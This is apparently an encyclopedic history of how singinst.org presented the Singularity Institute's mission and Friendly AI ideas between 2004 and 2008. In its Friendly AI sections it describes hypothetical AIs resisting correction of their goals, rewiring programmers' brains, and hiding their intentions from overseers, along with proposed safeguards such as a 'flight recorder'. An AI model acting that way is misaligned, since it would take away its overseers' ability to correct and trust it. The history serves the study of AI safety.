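# How singinst.org presented the Singularity Institute, 2004 to 2008

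## The institute, its website and how its old pages survive

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American nonprofit that set out to build an artificial intelligence smarter than any human and to work out beforehand how to make such a machine benevolent. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 and still exists under that name. Its website was at singinst.org from 2000 until 2012.

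Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000. Yudkowsky wrote about the design of artificial intelligence (AI), and Brian Atkins was an Internet entrepreneur. The two had met on the Extropy chat list, an online forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humans past their biological limits. Sources disagree about the founding day. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, gives 27 July. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives 22 July and omits Sabine Atkins. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute*, in a copy from April 2011, names all three founders and says the institute at first worked mainly over the Internet, with money from transhumanists and futurists. Most people therefore knew the institute through its website.

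### Singularity, seed AI and Friendly AI

Three terms recur throughout the site. The first, "Singularity," is in the institute's name. The institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, reprinted the opening of a web page called "What is the Singularity?" (Emerson, 2004), which defines the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence." According to the same passage, AI is the technology people mention most, but direct links between brains and computers, biological or genetic enhancement of the brain, and computer emulation of a scanned brain would also count.

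Another passage from the site, which a blogger copied on 26 April 2004 in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), explains the word "Singularity". Physicists' models stop working at a black hole's center, and the institute thought that people's attempts to picture the future fail in the same way once smarter-than-human minds are part of it. The event seemed so large to the institute because intelligence produces technology, so the first smarter minds could use technology to make even smarter ones, and the effect would snowball. The institute expected humanity to become capable of this within "the next few years or decades".

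When the institute obtained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would write a first version able to understand and change its own design. Each improved version would then be better at making further improvements.

The same announcement describes Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence". Yudkowsky's term means an AI whose makers design its goals to be benevolent toward humans and to stay that way. Keeping the goals benevolent matters because a seed AI, which rewrites its own program, could also change its goals. In May 2004 Emerson told readers that the theory of Friendly AI had to be sufficiently complete before the institute could responsibly start its own AI project.

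### A very small organization

Only a handful of people held these ambitions. Until their finances forced them to stop in November 2002, the Atkinses personally paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship, giving him $24,000 a year and rent-free living space on property they owned (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*).

On 4 March 2004 the institute announced Tyler Emerson as executive director. The 2005 Wikipedia copy gives the date as 11 March and counts Emerson as the second full-time employee. On 7 April the institute announced Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, as advocacy director, a role that was part-time at first. In its May newsletter it listed nine donors for March and April combined, thanked nine volunteers by name, and reported that the team for its planned AI project had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. Volunteers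 met every Sunday evening in a chat room.

According to Timelines, the institute moved from the Atlanta area of Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. The move may have been little more than Emerson taking up residence in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, near dozens of existing donors and supporters. Over the next few years the institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor. Emerson left in early 2009. That February Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, with posts from an earlier blog, *Overcoming Bias*, as its first material. By the end of the year the institute told supporters that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered it through LessWrong, a route that newcomers did not have between 2004 and 2008.

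Much of the site that Emerson took over dated from a rebuild in autumn 2002. Yudkowsky (2002) announced the new pages on 1 October in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*. They included "What is the Singularity?", "Why Work Toward the Singularity", a list of frequently asked questions, "Why Small Donations Matter" and twelve short introductory articles. By May 2004 the institute had revised its "About Us" and donations pages and added "Why We Need Friendly AI", along with pages for volunteers and for supporters who wanted to tell their friends.

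### The Wayback Machine

Readers looking for those pages now usually start with the Wayback Machine, a free service run by a digital library called the Internet Archive. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web, request each page much as a browser would, and store what the server sends back. The Internet Archive began collecting pages this way in 1996 and opened the collection to the public in 2001. A visitor enters an old address and picks a date from a calendar to see the stored copy, or snapshot.

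Every snapshot has a fourteen-digit code in its address that records the date and time of capture. The Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine* gives the example 20000229123340, which stands for 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40. According to Timelines, the earliest snapshot of singinst.org dates from 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the institute's founding.

The code records when the crawler copied the page, so it shows only that the text had been written by then. The text can be years older, as "What is the Singularity?" shows. Yudkowsky announced the page in October 2002, Emerson reprinted its opening in May 2004, and a blogger posted the same paragraph in November 2010 under the title *What is the Singularity?* (2010). If the blogger took it from the live site, the opening had stayed there for at least six years, and a snapshot from any year in between would be dated later than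 the text was written. A series of snapshots is more useful than a single one, because where two of them differ, the institute changed the page at some point between the two dates.

The Wayback Machine labels an archived page with the capture date of its main file, but the crawler may have fetched the page's other files at different times. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) found many archived pages whose parts were captured more than a year apart. This hardly matters for the wording of a plain page, which is normally in the main file, but pictures and banners may date from another time. Links can also lead to a different date. When the archive has no copy of a linked page from the same date, it shows the copy closest in date, and if it has none at all, it may fetch the page from the live web. A reader who starts on a home page from 2004 can end up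 on a donations page from 2006 without noticing, unless they check the date code after every click.

Some pages never got into the archive. Crawlers miss pages that nothing links to, and they cannot enter pages behind a password. A site's owner can also turn crawlers away with a file of instructions called robots.txt, or ask the Internet Archive to exclude the site. Saved pages can also be incomplete. *PixelConfig* (2026) compared live websites with their latest snapshots, looking for the Meta Pixel, a piece of tracking code. The snapshots lacked about 51% of the Pixels present on the live pages of 1,000 popular sites, and about 40% of those on 1,000 health sites. The loss should be much lower for singinst.org's prose, because tracking code relies on JavaScript, which the Internet Archive lists among the things that are hard to save, while it describes simple HTML as the easiest. *PixelConfig*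 also notes that crawlers visit popular sites more often and save them more completely, so coverage of a small charity's site would probably be thinner.

Institutions also leave old pages up. SIAI did sometimes remove them, as in October 2002, when it took down "An Introduction to the Singularity" as outdated. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, written before the institute existed, survives in a copy with a warning that much of it became obsolete after July 2000. *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length document of 2001, stayed in use longer. By May 2004 SIAI was calling it an "informal precursor" of the theory then in progress, in its newsletter. Some ten years after its publication, a LessWrong user noted in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* that the institute's list of frequently asked questions still linked to it and that many links inside it were dead, and wondered whether it was worth reading.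 A snapshot from 2007 is therefore good evidence of what a visitor could find that year, but much weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky or Emerson thought at the time.

### Newsletters, bloggers and tax forms

Other records fill some of the gaps, and a few are better dated. The institute posted its announcements to SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a public mailing list about superintelligent AI and transhumanism that started in February 2000. The list still carried SIAI news late in the period, when Fox (2008) forwarded a press release in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*.

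Emerson sent the first issue of *The SIAI Voice* to SL4 on 18 May 2004. It is a useful sample of the website because most items give a paragraph or two from a page and then link to the rest. The email's date also shows that the institute was promoting that text on that day, which no snapshot can show. But Emerson chose the excerpts to win over readers. The bulletin may not have lasted. Emerson planned an issue every other month, but the 2005 Wikipedia copy mentions a quarterly newsletter with another name, the *Singularity Update*, starting that December.

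Bloggers copied passages that interested them, and their posts usually have exact dates, but they also cut text. The April 2004 post has an ellipsis in the middle, with no indication of how much is missing. Copies also differ in small details. The newsletter prints "singularity" with a small s where the 2010 blog post has a capital, and the difference could come from either the newsletter's editor or the website.

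The institute also had to describe itself to the government, because American charities state their "primary exempt purpose" on Form 990, the return they file each year with the tax authority. These answers have known dates and were written for officials, so they are a useful check on pages written for donors. Timelines quotes SIAI's answers, which changed in 2007.

None of the singinst.org wording quoted here comes from a snapshot. The definition of the Singularity comes from the newsletter, and the black-hole passage from the April 2004 blog post. The short definitions of seed AI and Friendly AI come from Yudkowsky's 2001 announcement, as the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technology, published it. The date of the first snapshot and the Form 990 wording are second-hand, taken from Timelines.

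### Why emails from 2004 show an address from 2013

In the SL4 archive's copy of the May 2004 newsletter, Emerson's email address, the volunteers' chat server and every link to the institute's website are at intelligence.org, although SIAI did not use that domain until almost nine years later.

The institute changed its web address twice. Between 16 and 28 June 2012, according to Timelines, singinst.org began redirecting visitors to singularity.org, which the institute also controlled. The institute took the name MIRI on 30 January 2013 and also moved to a new site, intelligence.org. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced the site on 28 February and connected the redesign with a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. For some months singularity.org redirected visitors to intelligence.org. By August 2013 singularity.org belonged to Singularity University, a separate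 organization that had bought the Singularity Summit.

The archived newsletter's footer is dated 17 July 2013, when software generated the present version of the SL4 archive. By then somebody had evidently replaced singinst.org with intelligence.org throughout the old messages, presumably to keep the links working. The replacement seems to have affected only the domain, since the newsletter still uses the name Singularity Institute and its links to other websites look normal. A different mailing-list archive, generated in November 2002, still has the singinst.org addresses in Yudkowsky's message about the site upgrade. To look up one of the newsletter's links in the Wayback Machine, a reader therefore has to change intelligence.org back to singinst.org.

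Later relabeling has affected the institute's documents too. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim for was first titled "Collective Volition". The current edition, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), has MIRI's name at its head, though the text is described as "current as of May 2004".

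## How the site stated its purpose, from 2004 to 2008

In spring 2004 the institute described its purpose in two different ways. On 26 April, Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied a sentence from the site that called the institute a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". On 18 May, Emerson ended the first newsletter with a paragraph about "the pursuit of Friendly AI and responsible intelligence enhancement", which said the institute was "solely pursuing a beneficial singularity". Elsewhere in the issue he wrote of "humane AI", a "safe singularity" and a "Friendly singularity".

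Three weeks is very little time for a change of philosophy. Emerson, whose specialties included marketing and fundraising, was new to the job and may just have been replacing older text. The sentence also comes right after a cut in Nova's copy, and the missing text could have included a qualification.

The institute still meant to create the Singularity. According to the newsletter's progress report, its main effort was a planned software project to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. But the report also said that the institute's policy was not to start any project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone.

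In the closing paragraph, Emerson made a more practical argument to donors: intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so more of it would make problems such as preventing and treating Alzheimer's and AIDS much easier. SIAI concentrated on AI because it expected AI to be the first technology to raise intelligence significantly.

### The FAQ's case for working on AI

The newsletter also reprinted an answer from the site's FAQ explaining why SIAI's research focused on AI. The answer may be older than the newsletter, since the FAQ went online in the October 2002 upgrade.

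The institute compared AI with neuroelectronics, which connects electronics to the nervous system. It said that AI was easier to start on and that a small or medium-sized organization could do more to advance it. Its best guess, based on how fast the underlying technologies were moving, was that AI would arrive before brain-computer interfaces. It therefore concluded that anyone who wanted to accelerate the Singularity should accelerate AI, and that anyone who wanted "to protect the integrity of the singularity" should protect the integrity of AI, which meant Friendly AI.

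Both conclusions depend on the guess that AI would produce the first smarter-than-human minds. If brain-computer interfaces did so instead, work on AI would do much less to hasten the Singularity or to protect it. The institute acknowledged that the choice was complex, because a strategist has to consider how fast each technology is already moving and how far anyone can speed it up or influence it. It also expected an AI project to need fewer resources and to bring more benefit from partial successes. With enough money, it would have supported several projects.

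The answer does not address the possible conflict between the two aims. Faster progress in AI leaves everyone less time to work out how to make it Friendly, and SIAI's policy of waiting for a proof restrained only its own project. In 2006 a reader of Fight Aging!, a blog about life extension, raised the problem in a comment on the post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. The reader knew the usual defense that the sooner a group that cares about Friendly AI succeeds, the less likely a careless group is to get there first. But if the Singularity is more likely than not to be a disaster, the reader asked, why hasten it at all? The defense works only if SIAI's efforts help careful groups more than careless ones, and the FAQ answer gives no argument that they do.

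### Statements from 2005 and 2006

By August 2005, Emerson was describing the institute's work without using the word "Singularity", except in its name. *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near* (Emerson 2005), an email offering donors signed copies of a new book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, called SIAI a think tank for "beneficial artificial intelligence and ethical cognitive enhancement". The email kept the argument about humanitarian problems but replaced "intelligence" with "cognition". SIAI's additional goal was to foster "a broader discussion and understanding of beneficial artificial intelligence".

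The November 2005 copy of the Wikipedia article *Yudkowsky* has almost the same phrase, with "moral" instead of "beneficial", so one is probably a reworking of the other. In that article, however, the main goal is to develop a theory of Friendly AI and turn it into software, on the grounds that a Singularity's outcome depends heavily on how the first AI to surpass humans is built.

Emerson's email still referred anyone who wanted to know more about SIAI's "charitable purpose" to "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity", both from 2002. The Wikipedia copy calls them the institute's two main introductory pieces.

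The next dated description comes from the press release for the first Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to SL4 in April under the title *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The institute now worked to advance three research fields: beneficial AI, the Singularity, and global catastrophic risks from future technologies. It wanted to build a community of researchers "to accelerate these fields". This meant accelerating research, including research on risk, whereas in the FAQ the institute had wanted to accelerate AI itself.

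The release gave SIAI's main goal as "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI", without specifying who would create it. Five years earlier, in his 2001 announcement, Yudkowsky had written that the institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by itself designing, developing and teaching the seed AI.

### "The opportunity and the risk"

In 2007 the institute adopted a new opening, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quoted from the page for that year's matching challenge. The institute wrote that humanity would probably create a powerful AI in the coming decades, and that SIAI existed "to confront this urgent challenge - the opportunity and the risk". In this version, humanity in general creates the AI and the institute prepares for it.

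Another blogger, announcing the 2007 Summit, copied a longer version with three goals. The first was to further the science of "safe, beneficial advanced AI" through research and development, fellowships, grants and science education. The second was to further understanding of what AI means for society, through an "AI Impact Initiative" and the annual Summit. The third was to support education among students, to foster scientific research. The blogger missed the new emphasis, though, and introduced SIAI as an organization that wanted to lead the way in creating a beneficial Singularity, which is much closer to the language of 2004.

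The institute put an introductory video on YouTube on 16 May 2007 and started a series of interviews. On 28 May KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) announced a blog with research updates, papers, videos and news about AI and cognitive science. It described the institute's aim as making it more likely that "the promise of AI is realized for the benefit of everyone", with no mention of risk. The oldest surviving post, Yudkowsky's "The Power of Intelligence", dates from 10 July, according to Timelines, so anything the institute posted in the first six weeks seems to be lost.

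The Summit probably did more than any web page to shape the institute's public image. SIAI and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program organized the first one, a free one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Its speakers included Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the author Bill McKibben. Todd Davies, the program's associate director, said in the press release that some people worked to hasten the Singularity while others considered it unlikely or even dangerous. The organizers were therefore treating as an open question what the institute had called its sole purpose two years before.

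The 2007 Summit ran for two days in San Francisco under the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Emerson's invitation, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), explained that tickets cost only $50 because the institute wanted a large audience, to raise awareness of "an important 21st century issue". *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Modha, 2007) copied the official description, in which 17 speakers would discuss "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence".

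In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason* magazine, Bailey (2007) wrote that about 600 people attended the 2007 Summit. Bailey understood the institute's chief goal as ensuring that any smarter-than-human AI that emerged would be friendly to humans. The organizers subtitled the 2008 Summit, held in San Jose on 25 October, "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership", keeping the previous year's pairing of opportunity and risk.

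### What SIAI told the tax authority

The purpose that the Institute stated on its Form 990 changed only once in these years. According to Timelines, it was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 to 2006. From 2007 to 2009, it was "to develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", to support novel research, and to foster a research community focused on general AI and on "Safe and Friendly" AI. The Institute had already mentioned the research community in the 2006 press release.

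The new wording was probably a deliberate revision. *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart 2011), a review of the institute's finances for prospective donors, lists the type of tax return SIAI filed each year. SIAI used the short Form 990-EZ for 2002 to 2004, the full Form 990 for 2005 to 2007, and Form 990-EZ again for 2008. The stated purpose stayed the same through both switches and changed in a year when SIAI used the same form as the year before.

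In 2007, SIAI told the government that it would develop a general AI, but on its website it wrote mainly about furthering a science. It did support work on building a general AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel became its director of research that year, and in 2008 it gave a grant that helped found OpenCog, a general AI project that had 11 interns that summer. Someone who read only the 2007 web page could have underestimated how much the institute still wanted such a machine built.

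### From "Friendly" to "safe" and "beneficial"

The wording of short descriptions of the institute changed between 2004 and 2008, but neither Friendly AI nor the word "safe" was new. By 2001 the institute was already starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether an AI's actions would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile".

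| Description | "Friendly" | "Safe" | "Beneficial" | Singularity as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, May 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email to donors, August 2005 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Press release, April 2006 | No | No | Yes | Only as a research field |
| Website, mid-2007 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Form 990, 2000–2006 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Form 990, 2007–2009 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

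The term "Friendly AI" was most prominent in May 2004, when Emerson put it in the first sentence of his description. After that the institute tended to use "beneficial" in short texts for the public, but it kept "Friendly" on its tax returns through 2009. One likely reason it used "beneficial" is that journalists and Stanford students could understand the word at once, while "Friendly" was a technical term that needed explaining. Timelines quotes the purpose for 2010 to 2012, which refers to "safe" AI instead and adds a hope of improving the chances of "humanity surviving future technological advances".

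Yudkowsky wrote on his personal website that the word "Singularity" had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute was founded and had since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and he told readers to forget the word. The institute had helped to spread a broader meaning. In the 2006 press release, Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, defined the Singularity as a future period of extremely rapid technological change, which is quite different from the definition on SIAI's own site. SIAI had also been giving Kurzweil's book to donors.

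### Did SIAI turn from acceleration to risk in 2005?

A common account describes a more abrupt change of purpose. According to a later version of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the organization "to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence", and it has focused on the risks of AI since 2005.

Some evidence supports the date. According to Timelines, in 2005 the institute gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and two other venues, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. The institute's 2006 press release listed catastrophic risk among its research fields.

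SIAI was already concerned with risk well before 2005. "Friendly" was part of its official purpose from its first tax return, and in 2004 it had a policy against starting a dangerous project without proof that the result would be good. Timelines places Yudkowsky's realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality between 2000 and 2003. The institute's later tax returns and its grant to OpenCog show that it did not give up on building AI in 2005. The FAQ answer describes the institute of 2004 better than the Wikipedia sentence does, because it includes both acceleration and protection. Acceleration faded from new descriptions over the next three years, with no clear break in 2005.

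### The page that was still there in 2011

In 2011 a LessWrong user who was considering donating to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) found a page on its site that still said it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". The user thought this "somewhat gung-ho" and at odds with the rest of the site. By then the institute's official mission was to ensure that creating smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues from around the same period, gave the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement of machines.

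The page was most likely "Why Work Toward the Singularity". Another commenter quoted its continuation, which said that a well-supported Singularity effort might bring the transition forward by a few years and save millions of people who would otherwise have died. That argument fits the title, but the 2002 upgrade also included an introductory article on the long-term Singularity effort, which could have said the same thing. A snapshot of either page would show which one it was. If the sentence goes back to 2002, it was on the site throughout 2004 to 2008, and a visitor in 2007 could have read about "the opportunity and the risk" on one page and a promise to accelerate the transition on another.

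The user emailed the institute and learned that the sentence no longer reflected its position. A staff member agreed in the discussion that parts of the site were old, and asked for a list of pages to change, with suggested replacements. These replies show that the staff no longer believed the sentence in 2011, but not when they had stopped believing it.

Another commenter thought the complaint rested on a misunderstanding. In this commenter's view, "Singularity" implied a good one when the institute wrote the page, and writers left out the adjective to be brief. SIAI had since made people so aware that a Singularity could go badly that its own website was obsolete, the commenter argued. The institute's older texts only partly support this explanation. Its definition of the Singularity does not specify an outcome, and in May 2004 Emerson evidently thought the word needed "safe", "Friendly"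 or "beneficial" in front of it.

Even if the word did imply a good outcome, the passage about saving millions of lives is an argument for getting there sooner. The user also quoted the sentence only up to a semicolon, so the institute may have gone on to list other purposes, perhaps including protection, as in the FAQ. The user later volunteered to help with the website.

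## How the site presented Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's research

Before 2004, the site's fullest explanation of Friendly AI was *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky launched version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. Two shorter pages accompanied it. "Features of Friendly AI" summarized the design, and the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" gave recommendations for AI developers. Both pages were online by 2003, and MIRI's edition of *Creating Friendly AI* links to July 2011 snapshots of them on singinst.org, so visitors between 2004 and 2008 could very probably read them.

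Yudkowsky planned for the hardest case he could think of. He assumed that an AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could rewrite any part of itself, and that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes. He compared this to designing a toll bridge, where a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because it would fail once the AI got smarter. He thought the AI would have to want to be benevolent and keep wanting to be.

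### Why an AI would not punch back

Yudkowsky first argued that an intelligent system does not automatically have human motives. If you punch a person in the nose, they feel a rush of adrenaline and clench their fists before they have thought about it. Humans evolved this reaction because people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. An AI has no such evolutionary history, and a very young one might conclude only that it should not stand in that spot next time.

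To invent retaliation for itself, the AI would have to work out that the human meant to do damage, that the target was "the AI" rather than, for example, its memory chips, and that retaliating would change how people behaved later. Yudkowsky thought this would take "incredible genius". He treated selfishness and political rebellion similarly, as products of human evolution that people wrongly project onto machines.

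An AI does not automatically have kindness or common sense either. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI that valued fast traffic for its own sake. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, without malice, because it had never realized that this was bad.

### Correcting a mistaken goal

An AI without resentment could still resist its makers, as the institute explained in a short introductory article that KurzweilAI republished as *What is Friendly AI?* (2001). In the article's example, a factory AI has the ultimate goal, or "supergoal", of painting cars green, and the factory decides that it wants red cars. The AI predicts that if it accepts the new goal, it will paint cars red. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so it tries to prevent the change.

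Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called "external reference semantics", was to have the AI treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself. The AI would aim at whatever Friendliness really is, and would treat its current description of Friendliness as an approximation and what the programmers tell it as evidence about it.

*Creating Friendly AI* has a calculation that fits the car factory. If the AI is 90% sure that painting the cars green is right, then green is right in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds and wrong in 10,000. The programmers rarely condemn a correct action, so they call green wrong in only 9 of the 90,000 worlds where it is right, but in 9,000 of the 10,000 where it is wrong. That makes 9,009 worlds where they call green wrong, and in 9,000 of them it is. When the AI hears them say that green is wrong, its confidence that it has been making a mistake rises from 10%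 to 99.9%, so it has every reason to stop painting the cars green.

The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to stay in touch with its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being truly Friendly. More information could raise that probability. Yudkowsky preferred this incentive to a separate order to keep the programmers satisfied, which an AI might carry out by rewiring their brains.

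The method works only if the AI trusts what the programmers tell it. At first it would trust them because they had typed in that they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular and called the circularity "both irreducible and real", but not fatal.

### Surviving a rewrite

A seed AI would eventually replace the code its programmers wrote, including the code for its goals. To keep it benevolent, Yudkowsky wanted it to trace each part of its goal system to its source. His rule was that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. If an AI is typing "friendly" and gets "frqendly", it deletes the q because the q came from an accident, not its plan. If a programming slip or a stray burst of radiation altered its goals, the AI would likewise treat the change as an accident that came between the programmers' intentions and its behavior, and would repair the damage.

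When the AI rewrote itself, it would therefore be guided by what its programmers had been trying to build, rather than simply preserving its existing code. Yudkowsky wanted this to work even if the programmers decided that the whole theory of Friendliness was wrong, in which case the AI should be able to agree and redesign itself.

He also described a backup, a "flight recorder" that would store every input so that the programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. They could search those states for any thought of hiding its intentions from them. He expected that only very well-funded projects could afford one, and did not think SIAI would have that kind of money "from Day One".

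All of this is described in words, with some diagrams and a little probability. Nobody could have programmed an AI from it, and it does not prove that the goals would survive.

### What SIAI had published by 2004

In *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, Yudkowsky presented the 2001 draft as the first specific proposal for designing a benevolent AI. Three years later, however, in *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) mentioned it only in parentheses, as the "informal precursor" of a formal theory on which SIAI had made "strong progress".

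The rest of his update on the AI project was optimistic. The design for the seed AI was "close to completion". It derived from Yudkowsky's earlier paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", but was supposedly much more comprehensive and sophisticated. The two confirmed team members were enough for SIAI to begin looking for the rest of its "core team", people with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. The second member may have been Michael Wilson, since the 2005 copy of the Wikipedia article *Yudkowsky* names him as a researcher alongside Yudkowsky. The newsletter also lists a Michael Wilson as a donor of $200.

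Readers could check very little of this. "Levels of Organization", *Creating Friendly AI* and the shorter pages based on it were available to read, but the improved design and the formal theory were unpublished, so Emerson's statements were the only evidence of progress on them. In December 2005 a critic, Bill Hibbard, noted that SIAI had still published no details of its plan to prove that an AI's main goal would stay the same as the AI changed.

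The institute had also changed its mind about which part of building a Friendly AI was difficult. In 2001 it wrote that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all. By May 2004, according to Emerson, the AI design was nearly done and "a great deal of work" remained on Friendliness.

SIAI's policy of not starting any dangerous project without a proof was demanding, and far stricter than anything in the 2001 introduction, where the institute wrote only that Friendly AI looked possible. But Emerson did not explain what would count as a proof or who would check it. SIAI also gave up nothing by adopting the condition at the time, since it had neither a full team nor a finished theory.

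### Pages for newcomers

Much of "What is Friendly AI?" disputes ideas from films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The institute compared piling up safeguards against a hostile AI to charging at a door that seems locked but is ajar, because an AI would not be hostile unless somebody built it that way. The institute saw its task instead as creating an AI with a good nature.

The article also argued for starting early. Some features might have to be built in from the beginning, just as four-digit years would have been trivial to include in early software but were very expensive to add as 2000 approached. More computing power would make AI easier to build, but would not make Friendly AI easier.

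That last argument was probably the main one in "Why We Need Friendly AI". In the newsletter, Emerson summarized the page as "Why Moore's Law is no friend to Friendly AI research", referring to the steady growth in computing power. Elsewhere in the issue he called the page "The Necessity of Friendly AI" and used it to support the appeal for Yudkowsky's salary.

The institute's most ambitious attempt to reach the public that year was a separate website, 3 Laws Unsafe (asimovlaws.com), which took advantage of the release of the film *I, Robot* on 16 July 2004. The film was based on stories by Isaac Asimov, whose robots must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. In May, SIAI was still looking for designers, writers and people who could get the site a high search ranking. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson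 (2004) promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. The blog Boing Boing published an announcement from Emerson (2004) the day the film was released.

The press release called the laws dangerous but did not explain why. Yudkowsky had explained why two months earlier, in the essay then called "Collective Volition". He argued that a rule such as "do not harm humans" makes sense to people because they share a great deal of psychology, which an AI would lack. Even an AI that understood the rule perfectly would ignore everything the rules left out, so it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

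Emerson contrasted Asimov's laws with SIAI's "detailed approach", which used "advanced technical research" to create a humane mind, although the theory behind it was unfinished.

### Collective Volition

Yudkowsky's essay "Collective Volition" dealt with what a Friendly AI should aim for. Yudkowsky (2004) announced it in June on the Foresight Institute's website, in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, when the essay was on the SL4 wiki. He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the human species was okay with it. By August 2005 the essay was on the institute's own site, and *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a post on SL4, linked to it there while calling such ideas "highly science-fictional".

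In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had assumed that a Friendly AI would try to fulfill people's requests and protect them from things they had not agreed to. But people sometimes ask for the wrong thing. In an example from the essay, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A fulfills his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

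He then extended this to everyone. The AI would work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. A strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to stop safely rather than guess.

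Yudkowsky did not intend this as a permanent government. The AI's first job would be to find out what program humanity would want to run, which might not be an AI at all, and then to replace itself with that program. He changed his mind about some details within two days of writing the essay. He decided that the rules about agreement might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, so he no longer considered them essential to the starting program.

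In 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* had the AI learn what was Friendly mostly from its programmers. The main change in 2004 was Yudkowsky's view that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more of a vote than anyone else. The aim was not entirely new, because he had already wanted any competent team to end up with the same Friendly AI. The programmers would still have some influence, since they would have to define "volition" for the AI, and he acknowledged that the starting point would have a large effect on the outcome.

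The essay did not supply the formal theory that Emerson had mentioned. Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good aim was only moderately difficult. He considered the hardest part to be designing a goal framework that would not accidentally wipe out humanity, and he left that for later.

### Hibbard's criticisms and SIAI's replies

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the institute's most persistent critic in these years. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) made four objections on 9 May 2003. Yudkowsky answered all of them the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003).

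Two of the objections were about gaps in the theory. The first was that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The second was that only a superintelligence would know people well enough to apply the definition of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI*, so until one existed, the programmers would have to decide what the AI valued. Yudkowsky largely conceded both points. He wrote that the document was "confessedly incomplete" and that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He thought a young AI should stay out of the real world in the meantime.

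Hibbard also thought intelligence required learning from rewards and the senses, and that SIAI relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, the kind of probability calculation in the car example. Yudkowsky replied that learning from rewards follows from Bayesian reasoning.

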